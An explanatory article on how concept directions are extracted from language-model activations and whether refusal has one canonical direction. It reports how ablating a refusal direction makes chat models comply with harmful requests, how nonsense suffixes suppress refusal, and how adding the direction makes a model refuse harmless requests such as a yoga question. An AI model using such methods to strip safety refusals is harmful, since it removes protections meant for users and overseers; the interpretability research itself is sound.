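# How the Extraction Method Changes a Concept Direction in a Language Model, and Whether Refusal Has a Canonical One

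## How a concept direction is extracted, read and used

A language model handles text as long lists of numbers, which researchers often treat as points in a space of several thousand dimensions. Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, the points for reviews that praise a restaurant lie, on average, further along a certain line than the points for reviews that pan it. A *concept direction* is a unit vector (an arrow of length one) that a researcher takes to stand for a concept such as positive sentiment, truth, or refusal, where a chat model declines to do what a user asks. Researchers use these vectors to detect a concept while a model runs and to push the model's behaviour towards or away from it.

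There is no single method for extracting a concept direction, so two careful groups can start from the same model and the same concept and end up with different directions.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a running vector, the *residual stream*, and later work adopted this description. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added.

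Each layer does this twice. Its attention part brings in information from the streams of other tokens, and its feed-forward part (the MLP) then works on each token separately. Leaving out some details, with xᵢ for the vector at token i:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

next xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

An *activation* is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token of a text. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. A 50-token prompt therefore produces 1,600 activations, or about 6.5 million numbers, which a concept direction must reduce to 4,096.

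The individual coordinates have no meaning on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space and the model's weights with it, the model would behave exactly as before. This is one reason to look for concepts in directions, which need not line up with any coordinate axis.

Position matters because attention in these models lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can hold information about the whole text. In a chat model, the last token comes from the *chat template*, which wraps the user's message in markers. After the user's final word, the template adds one or more tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call these the post-instruction tokens. They have almost no content of their own,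 but they are a good place to look for information about the coming answer because the model has processed the full request by then and hasn't started to respond.

The chat template itself also changes the activations. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared chat models with their untuned base models. The difference between the two appeared to span 2.0 to 3.9 times as many dimensions when only the chat model received the template as when both did.

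### One extraction, step by step

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, for example, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) extracted a sentiment direction from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and other models.

They began with a *contrast set* of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative Yelp reviews, using some to compute the direction and the rest to test it. Building such a set requires a choice, because "without the concept" can mean either its opposite or its absence. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the example of "This film is wonderful", which can be contrasted with "This film is awful" (the opposite) or "This film lasts two hours" (the absence). The two comparisons generally yield different directions. Researchers also have to choose the wording. In work on whether models can tell that they are being tested,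 the usual method calls for prompts that announce an evaluation. Noël (2026) observes in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that many prompts fit this description and that there is no rule for picking one.

Next the researcher runs the model on every text and records its activations. If it is a chat model, the researcher must also decide whether to apply the chat template. Sadeghi and Becker left it off.

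The next step is to choose a layer. They took layer 14 of 32, which they had settled on beforehand. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, a benchmark of 17 concepts, instead took whichever of three candidate layers best separated texts with a concept from texts without it. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, that was layer 31, almost at the end of the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies whether a model notices concepts that researchers inject into its activations, mostly uses layer 37 of Gemma3-27B because interventions there produced the behaviour under study most often.

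The researcher also has to get one vector from many tokens. Sadeghi and Becker read the last token of each review. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues average over the tokens, which is the most common form of *token pooling*. Agarwal counts 19 possible rules, including averages over the last few tokens or over selected parts of speech, and complains that published work typically picks one without trying the others. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports a very large gap, across 512 concepts, in how well directions steer depending on the token they come from. Some researchers, including Arditi and colleagues in their work on refusal, compute a candidate direction for every layer and several positions and keep the one that does best on held-out prompts. The final direction then depends on the test used to choose it.

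What remains is arithmetic. Average the activations of the texts with the concept to get μ₁, average the others to get μ₀, subtract, and divide by the length of the result:

w = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The vector μ₁ − μ₀ is the *mean difference*. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that it captures the concept alone only if whatever else the activations encode has a similar average in both groups. If the positive reviews are longer, or more often about sushi, the vector will include length and sushi along with sentiment, and nothing in the formula can remove them. Matched pairs partly solve this problem. For seven of the 17 concepts, Agarwal made each negative text by rewriting a positive one without the relevant phrases, which keeps the topic the same.

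Dividing the arrow by its length preserves its direction but discards the length, which measures how far apart the two groups sit. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) normalises so that the researcher alone sets the size of a later push along the arrow. Raw lengths would also be useless for comparing models, since the average variance per dimension within a group is about 0.01 in the Llama model that Sadeghi and Becker used and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model.

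A researcher may also correct the mean difference for how activations vary within each group before normalising, which generally changes its direction. Extraction also involves smaller decisions that papers rarely report. When Noël set out to reproduce a published pipeline, its description left open whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, whether to cut off long prompts, and which newline convention to use in the prompt file.

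### Reading and acting

A researcher can use w in two ways. The first is *reading*, which means computing the score w·h, the dot product of the direction with an activation h, by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Researchers treat a high score as a sign that the concept is present, and they call a direction used this way a *probe*. They usually measure its quality by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

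*Acting* means changing the activations while the model runs and watching what happens to its output. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction:

h → h + a·w

Here a is the strength, and a negative a pushes the other way. *Directional ablation* removes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

h → h − w(w·h)

A two-dimensional example shows how steering and ablation differ. Suppose the group averages are (5, 3) and (1, 0). Their difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives w = (0.8, 0.6). An activation h = (2, 1) has the score 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Steering with strength 5 moves h to (6, 4) and raises the score to 7.2. Ablating the original h instead moves it to (0.24, −0.32), where the score is 0. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whatever its score. The size of the change under ablation depends on the text, and is zero for an activation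 with no component along w.

The same direction can serve as both a probe and a push, and researchers often use it that way, but the two transform differently when the coordinates change. If we change the units of the first coordinate in the toy case so that its values become ten times larger, the push (0.8, 0.6) becomes (8, 0.6), while a probe that started with the same numbers must become (0.08, 0.6) to give the same scores as before. Sadeghi and Becker encounter this difference when they carry directions from one model to another. They need a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's for a steering direction, and the transpose of a linear map from the second model's activations to the first's for a probe. So a direction that detects a concept well is not necessarily the one that changes it.

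### How much agreement is a cosine of 0.4?

To compare two directions, researchers use *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them. For unit vectors, this equals their dot product. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost never point even roughly the same way, although in a plane they quite often do.

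If we take one of the two random directions as an axis, the cosine between them is the other direction's coordinate along that axis. That other direction has length 1, so the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) works out the exact distributions.

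A cosine of 0.4 between two versions of a refusal direction would be more than 25 times that size, far too large to arise by chance. But the two vectors would still be about 66 degrees apart. Only 16% (0.4 squared) of either vector's squared length lies along the other, and the other 84% is perpendicular to it. Steering along one by a given amount therefore raises the score on the other by 0.4 of that amount, and also moves the activation by about 0.92 of that amount in a perpendicular direction, which doesn't affect that score.

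A cosine of 0.4 is less impressive than the comparison with chance suggests, because activations don't spread evenly over the space. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* computed vectors for a large set of concepts, 500 by default, in the 5,376 dimensions of Gemma3-27B. The cosines between pairs of vectors averaged 0.032, but their standard deviation was 0.281, which is about twenty times what random directions would give. A cosine of 0.4 is only about 1.3 standard deviations above that average, so the vectors for two quite different concepts could have a cosine that high. A cosine well above 1/√d shows that two directions are related, but it takes much more to show that they represent the same concept.

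### Three meanings of "pooled"

The word "pooled" causes needless confusion in this literature, since it has three unrelated meanings and papers don't always say which one they intend.

Token pooling, as above, combines the activations of several tokens of one text into a single vector. It happens before any comparison between groups.

A group's covariance describes how its activations vary around their average and which coordinates vary together. To get a *pooled covariance*, Sadeghi and Becker average the two groups' covariances, Σ₀ and Σ₁, weighted by the share π of texts that have the concept. The result is the *within-class covariance*, Σ_W = (1 − π)Σ₀ + πΣ₁. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues instead use "pooled" for the covariance of all the texts together, which is the same average plus a term for the distance between the two group means.

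Finally, "pooled" can mean that an analysis compares whole groups and ignores which texts are paired. This doesn't change the mean difference, because the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference of the averages. It can change the results of methods that also account for spread. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026), a statistics paper, gives a simulated example with correlated pairs. The best direction for telling the members of a pair apart reaches an effect size of 3.34, while the direction from the standard group-level method reaches 3.27. The loss is small in this example, but the two directions move further apart as the correlation within pairs grows.

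### What would make a direction canonical

A direction is *canonical* if the model and the concept alone determine it. This could happen because every reasonable extraction method gives the same direction. It could also happen if the methods disagree but one has a justification the others lack, such as recovering the direction that the model's later layers respond to. There may also be no canonical direction, in which case "the refusal direction" means only the direction a particular team got with a particular method.

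Researchers have defended four views on whether a concept such as refusal has one correct direction. Arditi and colleagues hold that a single direction mediates refusal and that the mean difference finds it. Those who favour a covariance correction argue that the mean difference ignores how activations vary within each group, and that the direction should be adjusted for this variation. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the single direction with a cone of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour isn't enough to determine a unique direction, because infinitely many directions would change its output in nearly the same way.

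## The view that refusal is one direction, found by the mean difference

A chat model refuses a request for malware and a request for a defamatory article in much the same words, though the two requests have little in common. Perhaps the model condenses many kinds of harmful request into one internal signal that triggers refusal. Arditi and colleagues first proposed this in April 2024, in a forum post titled *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They had started by looking for the individual attention heads and neurons behind refusal, but the rough circuit they found gave them little insight. So they looked instead for a bottleneck, a single feature that all refusals pass through. If there is one, erasing it should stop the model from refusing, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

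### Two tests on 13 models

In the paper that followed, Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed mean differences in activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then picked one to use in both tests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests, but they largely stopped refusing when the direction was ablated.

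The team scored each answer twice, once by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with a separate model that flags unsafe content. The two scores can disagree. For example, when an altered Llama-3 70B was asked to prove that the Earth is flat, it said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. This answer is neither a refusal nor harmful.

Adding the direction instead made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga could be dangerous. The effect varied a lot between models. On the validation prompts, adding the direction brought the average log-odds of a refusal (0 means even odds) to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B.

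The intervention left most other abilities intact, which matters because a model too damaged to work properly would also stop refusing. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed in most of the models. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Its questions touch on stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics models refuse, so the direction may carry something broader than refusal. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" acknowledges that it could stand for "harm" or "danger".

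Appending certain nonsense strings to a harmful request gets a model to comply. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. This result, obtained without editing activations, suggests that the direction is part of how the model normally decides whether to refuse, although the experiment covers only one string and one small model.

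The Llama-2 models fit the bottleneck picture less well. With the direction removed, the 70B version gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests in a second test set. Adding its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety rules, reduced this to 4.4%. The same prompt made little difference in Qwen models. Either the Llama-2 models have another route to refusal that written rules can activate, or the rules change the answers without involving refusal.

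### One vector out of 160

Calling the result "the" refusal direction hides the choice of a layer and token position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and its chat template puts five tokens after the user's instruction, so the same harmful and harmless prompts and the same formula give 5 × 32 = 160 mean differences.

Arditi and colleagues discarded candidates that failed to induce refusal when added or that disturbed the model's answers to harmless prompts. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might just correspond to the word "I", which begins many refusals. Ablating such a direction would prevent "I cannot" without revealing how the model decides whether to refuse. From the remaining candidates, they kept the one whose ablation lowered refusal most on held-out prompts. The selected direction came from the last token in nine of the 13 models and from an earlier token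 in the other four. Its depth ranged from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through the network. The forum post had used a simpler rule based only on the effect of ablation.

The team selected this direction from the candidates because it passed both tests, so its success on new prompts shows that at least one candidate works, not that a typical mean difference would. The paper acknowledges this, describing itself as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of extraction.

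Their rule also depends on knowing how a model words its refusals, since it measures refusal by the probability of a few typical first tokens. An answer that begins "I can do that" would count as a refusal. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) replaced this with a rule that uses only activations. They start with the same kind of candidates, taken from five positions at every layer, and find the 10% of layers where activations for harmful and harmless prompts are least similar. They then add each candidate while the model processes harmless prompts, and measure the cosine between the resulting average activation and the usual average for harmful prompts. They also ablate the candidate on harmful prompts and measure the cosine between that average and the usual one for harmless prompts. After some filtering, they choose the candidate with the highest sum of the two cosines.

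On seven models where both rules selected a candidate, they chose the same position and layer in only two. The selected layers never differed by more than one, though, and steering generally worked about equally well with either choice. One would expect roughly these results if a single direction persisted across neighbouring layers and tokens, but also if many different candidates worked, and similar steering effects alone can't distinguish these explanations.

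Siu and colleagues also instructed models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. When only the validation prompts included this instruction, their rule picked the same position and layer as before in 10 of 12 cases. When the prompts used to compute the mean differences also included it, the direction lost most of its effect in Qwen2.5-72B but still worked in the Llama-3.1 models, even though those models refused both the harmful and the harmless prompts being contrasted. The two groups of prompts still differed in whether the request was harmful, so the direction probably reflects the model's recognition of harm at least as much as its decision to refuse.

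The one-direction view also fails outright in some models. For Gemma-2-27B, the original selection rule found no acceptable candidate, and the one COSMIC picked had almost no effect with ordinary ablation and addition. Another candidate worked much better with a modified edit that resets the component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero. In models with weakened safety training, adding more of the direction sometimes made them refuse less. Siu and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal isn't a simple linear quantity in those models, or that the mean difference misses it. Adding too much of the direction may also move activations outside the range in which the model behaves normally.

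### Why take averages instead of training a classifier?

The obvious alternative to the mean difference is logistic regression, which adjusts a direction until scores along it predict the labels as well as possible. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued that a direction can predict the labels better but be a worse match for the one the model uses to represent the concept. For example, a model might represent truth along one direction and a second feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it, with the second feature varying among the statements independently of whether they are true.

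In a two-dimensional example, let truth lie along (1, 0), with the value 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A second feature lies along (0.6, 0.8) and takes values spread evenly between −3 and 3. It averages zero in both groups, so the mean difference is (2, 0), which points exactly along truth. The two groups' scores along that direction overlap, however, because the second feature can shift them by up to 1.8 either way. Logistic regression finds (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the second feature and separates the groups without error. This makes it the better probe, but it lies 37 degrees away from truth. It is also less precise for steering, because moving one unit along it adds 1.25 units of truth and subtracts 0.75 units of the second feature.

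As with the restaurant reviews, this works only if the second feature has the same average in both groups. The advantage also applies only to finding the feature. Marks and Tegmark correct the mean difference for covariance when they classify data like the training set.

To see which directions a model responds to, they trained both kinds of direction on statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and tested them on claims about what Spanish words mean. They added or subtracted each direction at a few places in the model and measured how far the model's answer moved between TRUE and FALSE. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. Each cell below gives the effect of shifting false statements toward TRUE, then the effect of shifting true statements toward FALSE.

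| Source of the direction | Llama-2 13B, logistic regression | Llama-2 13B, mean difference | Llama-2 70B, logistic regression | Llama-2 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negated statements | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
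| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

For the truth directions in the 13B model, the mean difference had roughly two to six times the effect of logistic regression, although the two methods classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70B model, this difference in effect mostly disappeared, and logistic regression had the larger effect in two of the eight comparisons. These results support the argument strongly for the 13B model and weakly for the 70B model.

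The directions in the last row come from text that is neither true nor false and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. They did poorly as probes for truth, on some datasets worse than chance, but the mean difference from this text still moved the 13B model's verdicts by 0.70 and 0.54. This may be because likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish test statements. A direction can evidently change a model's judgement of truth without being a truth direction, and a direction could likewise change whether a model refuses without being a refusal direction.

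### A guarantee for the worst case

In a 2023 post, *Diff-in-Means Concept Editing Is Worst-Case Optimal*, Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI offered a theoretical reason why the mean difference works. Suppose the model computes a linear score for a concept, β·h + α, from an activation h, and the researcher doesn't know β. The researcher's labels may also be flawed, since what people label as harmful may not match what the model treats as harmful. The theorem assumes only that the model's score predicts those labels better than a constant guess.

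Let δ be the mean difference. The assumption implies that β·δ is positive. Otherwise, texts with the concept would score no higher on average than texts without it, and under the usual loss functions such a score can't predict the concept better than a constant guess. Conversely, any β with a positive β·δ beats a constant guess after suitable rescaling and shifting. The assumption therefore rules out only half of the possible directions for β.

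Pushing along δ raises the model's score for every β that remains possible, while pushing along any other direction lowers it for some possible β. In the earlier toy example, δ = (4, 3), and β could be (−1, 2), because β·δ = −4 + 6 = 2. With that β, a push of one unit along (1, 0) lowers the score by 1, but a push of one unit along δ, which is (0.8, 0.6), raises it by 0.4. The result doesn't depend on the choice of linear coordinates, because changing them leaves β·δ the same.

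A follow-up post from EleutherAI gives a companion result for erasure. It derives the smallest edit that stops every linear classifier from beating chance, when the editor knows each text's label. With two groups of equal size, this edit moves texts with the concept by −½δ and texts without it by +½δ, so that the averages meet in the middle. It is the smallest edit under any weighting of the coordinates. It removes only what a linear classifier could find, and can make the concept easier for a non-linear classifier to detect.

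These arguments support using the mean difference when the researcher doesn't know β. The theorem guarantees the sign of the change but not its size, so a push along δ achieves almost nothing if β is almost perpendicular to δ. If the researcher knew β, the most effective push of a given length would be along β, and the theorem gives no reason to expect β and δ to coincide. The theorem also assumes that the model reads the concept linearly, but the edited activations pass through further non-linear layers. Finally, it applies to each of the 160 candidates in Llama-3 8B separately, so it can't identify one of them as the refusal direction.

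### Other languages and other reasons to refuse

If a model has a general refusal signal, a direction computed from English prompts should also work in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language. Ablating directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts did the same, and compliance approached or exceeded 90% across the languages in which the models normally refuse. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai reduced compliance to near zero in most cases. The directions were roughly parallel across languages.

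The agreement across languages is some of the best evidence for the single-direction view. The languages differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, so the wording of the prompts can't explain it. The content of the prompts still could, because they are translations of one another, and any difference in topic between the harmful and harmless sets appears in every language.

Yoruba was the exception. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the English direction cut Yoruba compliance from 58% to 28%, while compliance in most other languages fell to zero. Wang and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters outside English. They argue that models share a direction across languages but often fail to move harmful requests far enough along it.

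*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) later found much less agreement among less common languages. Only the Belarusian direction was parallel to the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01, and had next to no effect on refusals in English. A comparison across all layers found a related signal for Bashkir, but around layers 35 to 40, whereas the English direction came from layer 30. So the claim of a universal direction holds fairly well for languages in which models have learned to refuse reliably, but even a shared signal may appear at different layers in different languages.

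Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as not knowing the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had a request the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the cosines between the mean differences for the two kinds were 0.70 to 0.79, or angles of about 46 to 37 degrees. These cosines are upper limits because they come from the layer where the two mean differences agreed most.

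The overlap was also asymmetric. A probe trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and determines the reason in later layers. The large shared component is consistent with the bottleneck idea, but the two directions are about 40 degrees apart, so refusal is not a single direction here. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) also reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.

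### What passing both tests doesn't rule out

The experiments show that a single vector is enough to induce or suppress refusal in many models, with little damage to their other abilities. Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. It is necessary in the sense that the models largely stop refusing without it. Other directions could also be necessary in this sense.

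A hypothetical model refuses whenever the first two coordinates of an activation add up to more than 1.2. Harmful requests are at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 1), with a length of about 1.41. Ablating this direction brings the sum for a harmful request to 0, and the model stops refusing. Adding the mean difference to a harmless request brings the sum to 2, and the model refuses. But ablating only the first coordinate also stops the refusals, because it lowers the sum for a harmful request to 1, and adding 1.41 to that coordinate makes the model refuse a harmless request. The second coordinate works just as well, although it is perpendicular to the first. A researcher who tried only one of these three directions would find that ablating it stops refusals and adding it causes them, and could easily conclude that it was the refusal direction.

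## The view that the direction must be corrected for covariance

The mean difference ignores how widely activations scatter around the two group averages. This causes problems when activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose a request's topic moves activations along one direction with a standard deviation of 10, while refusal shifts them by 1 along another. With 128 requests in each group, the averages will typically differ by about 10 × √(2/128) = 1.25 along the topic direction by chance, even if both groups come from the same mix of topics. The mean difference would then point more towards topic than towards refusal. A systematic imbalance in topic between the groups has the same effect, and collecting more requests doesn't remove it.

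Researchers who favour a covariance correction therefore give less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each group. A two-dimensional example shows why. Let two equally large, normally distributed groups have a mean difference of Δμ = (2, 1) and a within-class covariance of Σ = diag(4, 0.25). Within each group, the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, so the group means are one standard deviation apart in the first coordinate and two in the second. The second coordinate is the better guide to which group a text belongs to, but the mean difference gives it half as much weight as the first.

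### The Fisher discriminant

A good probe makes the gap between the groups' average scores large compared with the scatter of scores within each group. For a probe w, the gap is w·Δμ and the variance within a group is wᵀΣw, so the task is to maximise

J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Whitening makes the answer easy to find. Multiply every activation by Σ^(−1/2), which here halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The activations now have a variance of 1 in every direction, so only the gap matters, and the best probe points along the mean difference, which has become (1, 2). On a whitened activation (0.5h₁, 2h₂), this probe gives the score 0.5h₁ + 4h₂, so in the original coordinates it is (0.5, 4). For any Σ that has an inverse, the same argument gives the Fisher discriminant:

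w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

In the example, the discriminant lies 56° from Δμ. For normally distributed groups that share a covariance, the AUROC of a probe is Φ(√(J/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. J is 1.54 for the mean difference and 5 for the discriminant, which gives AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.94. Under these assumptions, no other score, linear or non-linear, has a higher AUROC than the discriminant.

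In practice the formula usually can't be used, because Σ has no inverse. Once each group's average is subtracted, the activations from 256 texts in two groups vary in at most 254 independent directions. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, that leaves at least 3,842 independent directions in which the estimated variance is zero, and the formula would have to divide by zero. The true variance in those directions isn't zero, but the sample is too small to measure it.

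The standard remedy is to add the same amount λ to the variance in every direction:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

When λ is very large, λI dominates Σ and the result points nearly along Δμ. As λ shrinks, the correction grows, and at λ = 0 the result is the Fisher discriminant, if Σ has an inverse. The middle row below uses λ = 2.125, the average variance of the two coordinates. The last column gives the share of the distance between the group averages that remains after ablating the direction.

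| Direction | Unit vector | Angle from Δμ | AUROC | Mean gap left by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (λ → ∞) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0° | 0.81 | 0% |
| λ = 2.125 | (0.61, 0.79) | 26° | 0.87 | 43% |
| Fisher discriminant (λ = 0) | (0.12, 0.99) | 56° | 0.94 | 83% |

Sadeghi and Becker show that when Σ has no inverse, w_λ instead approaches the part of Δμ that is perpendicular to every within-group deviation in the sample. All the training texts in a group have the same score along that direction, so it separates the groups perfectly. With so many more dimensions than texts, this would generally happen even if the labels were random. The earlier truth example had a similar limit. All the variation within its groups lay along (0.6, 0.8), and the part of (2, 0) perpendicular to that points along (0.8, −0.6), the direction logistic regression found. But in that example the second feature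 really was the only source of variation within the groups, whereas in a language model the directions without such variation are an accident of which texts the researcher collected.

So the correction produces a range of directions that depends on λ, which the researcher has to choose. Sadeghi and Becker found that detection and steering work best with directions from different parts of that range.

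The correction also does not separate nuisance variation from variation in the concept. Harmful requests range from rude jokes to weapons, so harmfulness may vary widely within the harmful group, and the discriminant would then give less weight to part of the concept. Conversely, if every harmful prompt ended in a full stop and every harmless one in a question mark, the discriminant would give that small difference a great deal of weight because it is perfectly consistent.

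### Filters and patterns

Suppose one microphone picks up a voice and a hum, and another picks up only the hum. To recover the voice, you subtract the second signal from the first, which means using the weights (1, −1). The voice reaches only the first microphone, so its pattern across the two recordings is (1, 0). The second microphone has a large weight even though it picks up none of the voice.

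Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain recordings in 2014, calling the weights that recover a signal a *filter* and the way the signal appears in the data its *pattern*. Neuroscientists use the distinction when they want to know where a signal comes from. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts its decoders' weights into patterns because decoders often cancel noise from elsewhere by putting weight on brain areas with no relevant signal. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* does the same to find which areas of the cortex contribute to its decoder.

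The conversion multiplies the filter by the covariance of the data. For a single filter, this gives the pattern up to scale:

pattern ∝ Σ_h w

Here Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations together, and Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where Σ is the within-class covariance and π is the share of texts that have the concept. If w is the Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ, multiplying it by the first term gives Δμ and multiplying it by the second gives a multiple of Δμ. The mean difference is therefore, up to scale, the pattern that corresponds to the discriminant when the discriminant is used as a filter. In the example, with equal groups, the rows of Σ_h are (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying Σ_h by the discriminant (0.5, 4) gives (4.5, 2.25), which is 2.25 times the mean difference (2, 1).

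The discriminant and the mean difference conflict less than they seem to, because the discriminant is the better direction for measuring a concept, while the mean difference shows how activations differ when the concept is present. Marks and Tegmark use both. When new texts resemble the training data, their "mass-mean" probe scores an activation h by Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹h, which is the Fisher discriminant, but they treat Δμ itself as the truth direction. Belrose's worst-case theorem is about pushing activations along a direction, so it gives no reason to prefer the mean difference as a probe.

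*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights and patterns of 150 trained probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, which correspond to angles of about 73° and 77°. The pattern and the mean difference were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99.

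The 0.99 agreement between the pattern and the mean difference confirms that the probes fit well, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the mean difference. A pattern records how each coordinate varies with the probe's score, and if the probe fits its training texts well, its scores closely follow the labels. The mean difference records how each coordinate varies with the labels, up to scale, so the pattern and the mean difference nearly have to agree.

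The same work found that probe weights depend more on the particular texts than the mean difference does. Each probe was trained five times on overlapping parts of the data. Between the two versions that agreed least, the median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the mean difference. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) used a harder test, in which the two halves of the data covered different topics. For English texts, the mean differences from the two halves agreed better than the probe weights in all four models. The gap ranged from 0.724 against 0.182 in one model to 0.460 against 0.371 in another. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the researchers chose the layers where mean differences agreed best.

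*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used continuum regression to move gradually from the filter to the pattern. It tested the directions on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the type of bird tends to match the background, and results improved steadily as the directions approached the pattern. This is only one image dataset, but one would expect a filter to do well on it, because the background is a known nuisance that the filter can cancel.

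### Why a probe is not a displacement

The example's whitened mean difference, (1, 2), corresponds to two directions in the original coordinates, depending on whether you use it as a displacement or a probe. To use it as a displacement of the activation, you undo the whitening by doubling the first number and halving the second. This gives the mean difference, (2, 1), which is the pattern. To use it as a probe, you need the numbers that give the same scores on the original activations. These are (0.5, 4), the discriminant, which is the filter.

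The earlier example, in which a coordinate changed its units, is one case of a general rule. If a change of coordinates turns every activation h into Ah, it turns a displacement v into Av, while a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that gives consistent results in every coordinate system is the one that sends every probe to zero.

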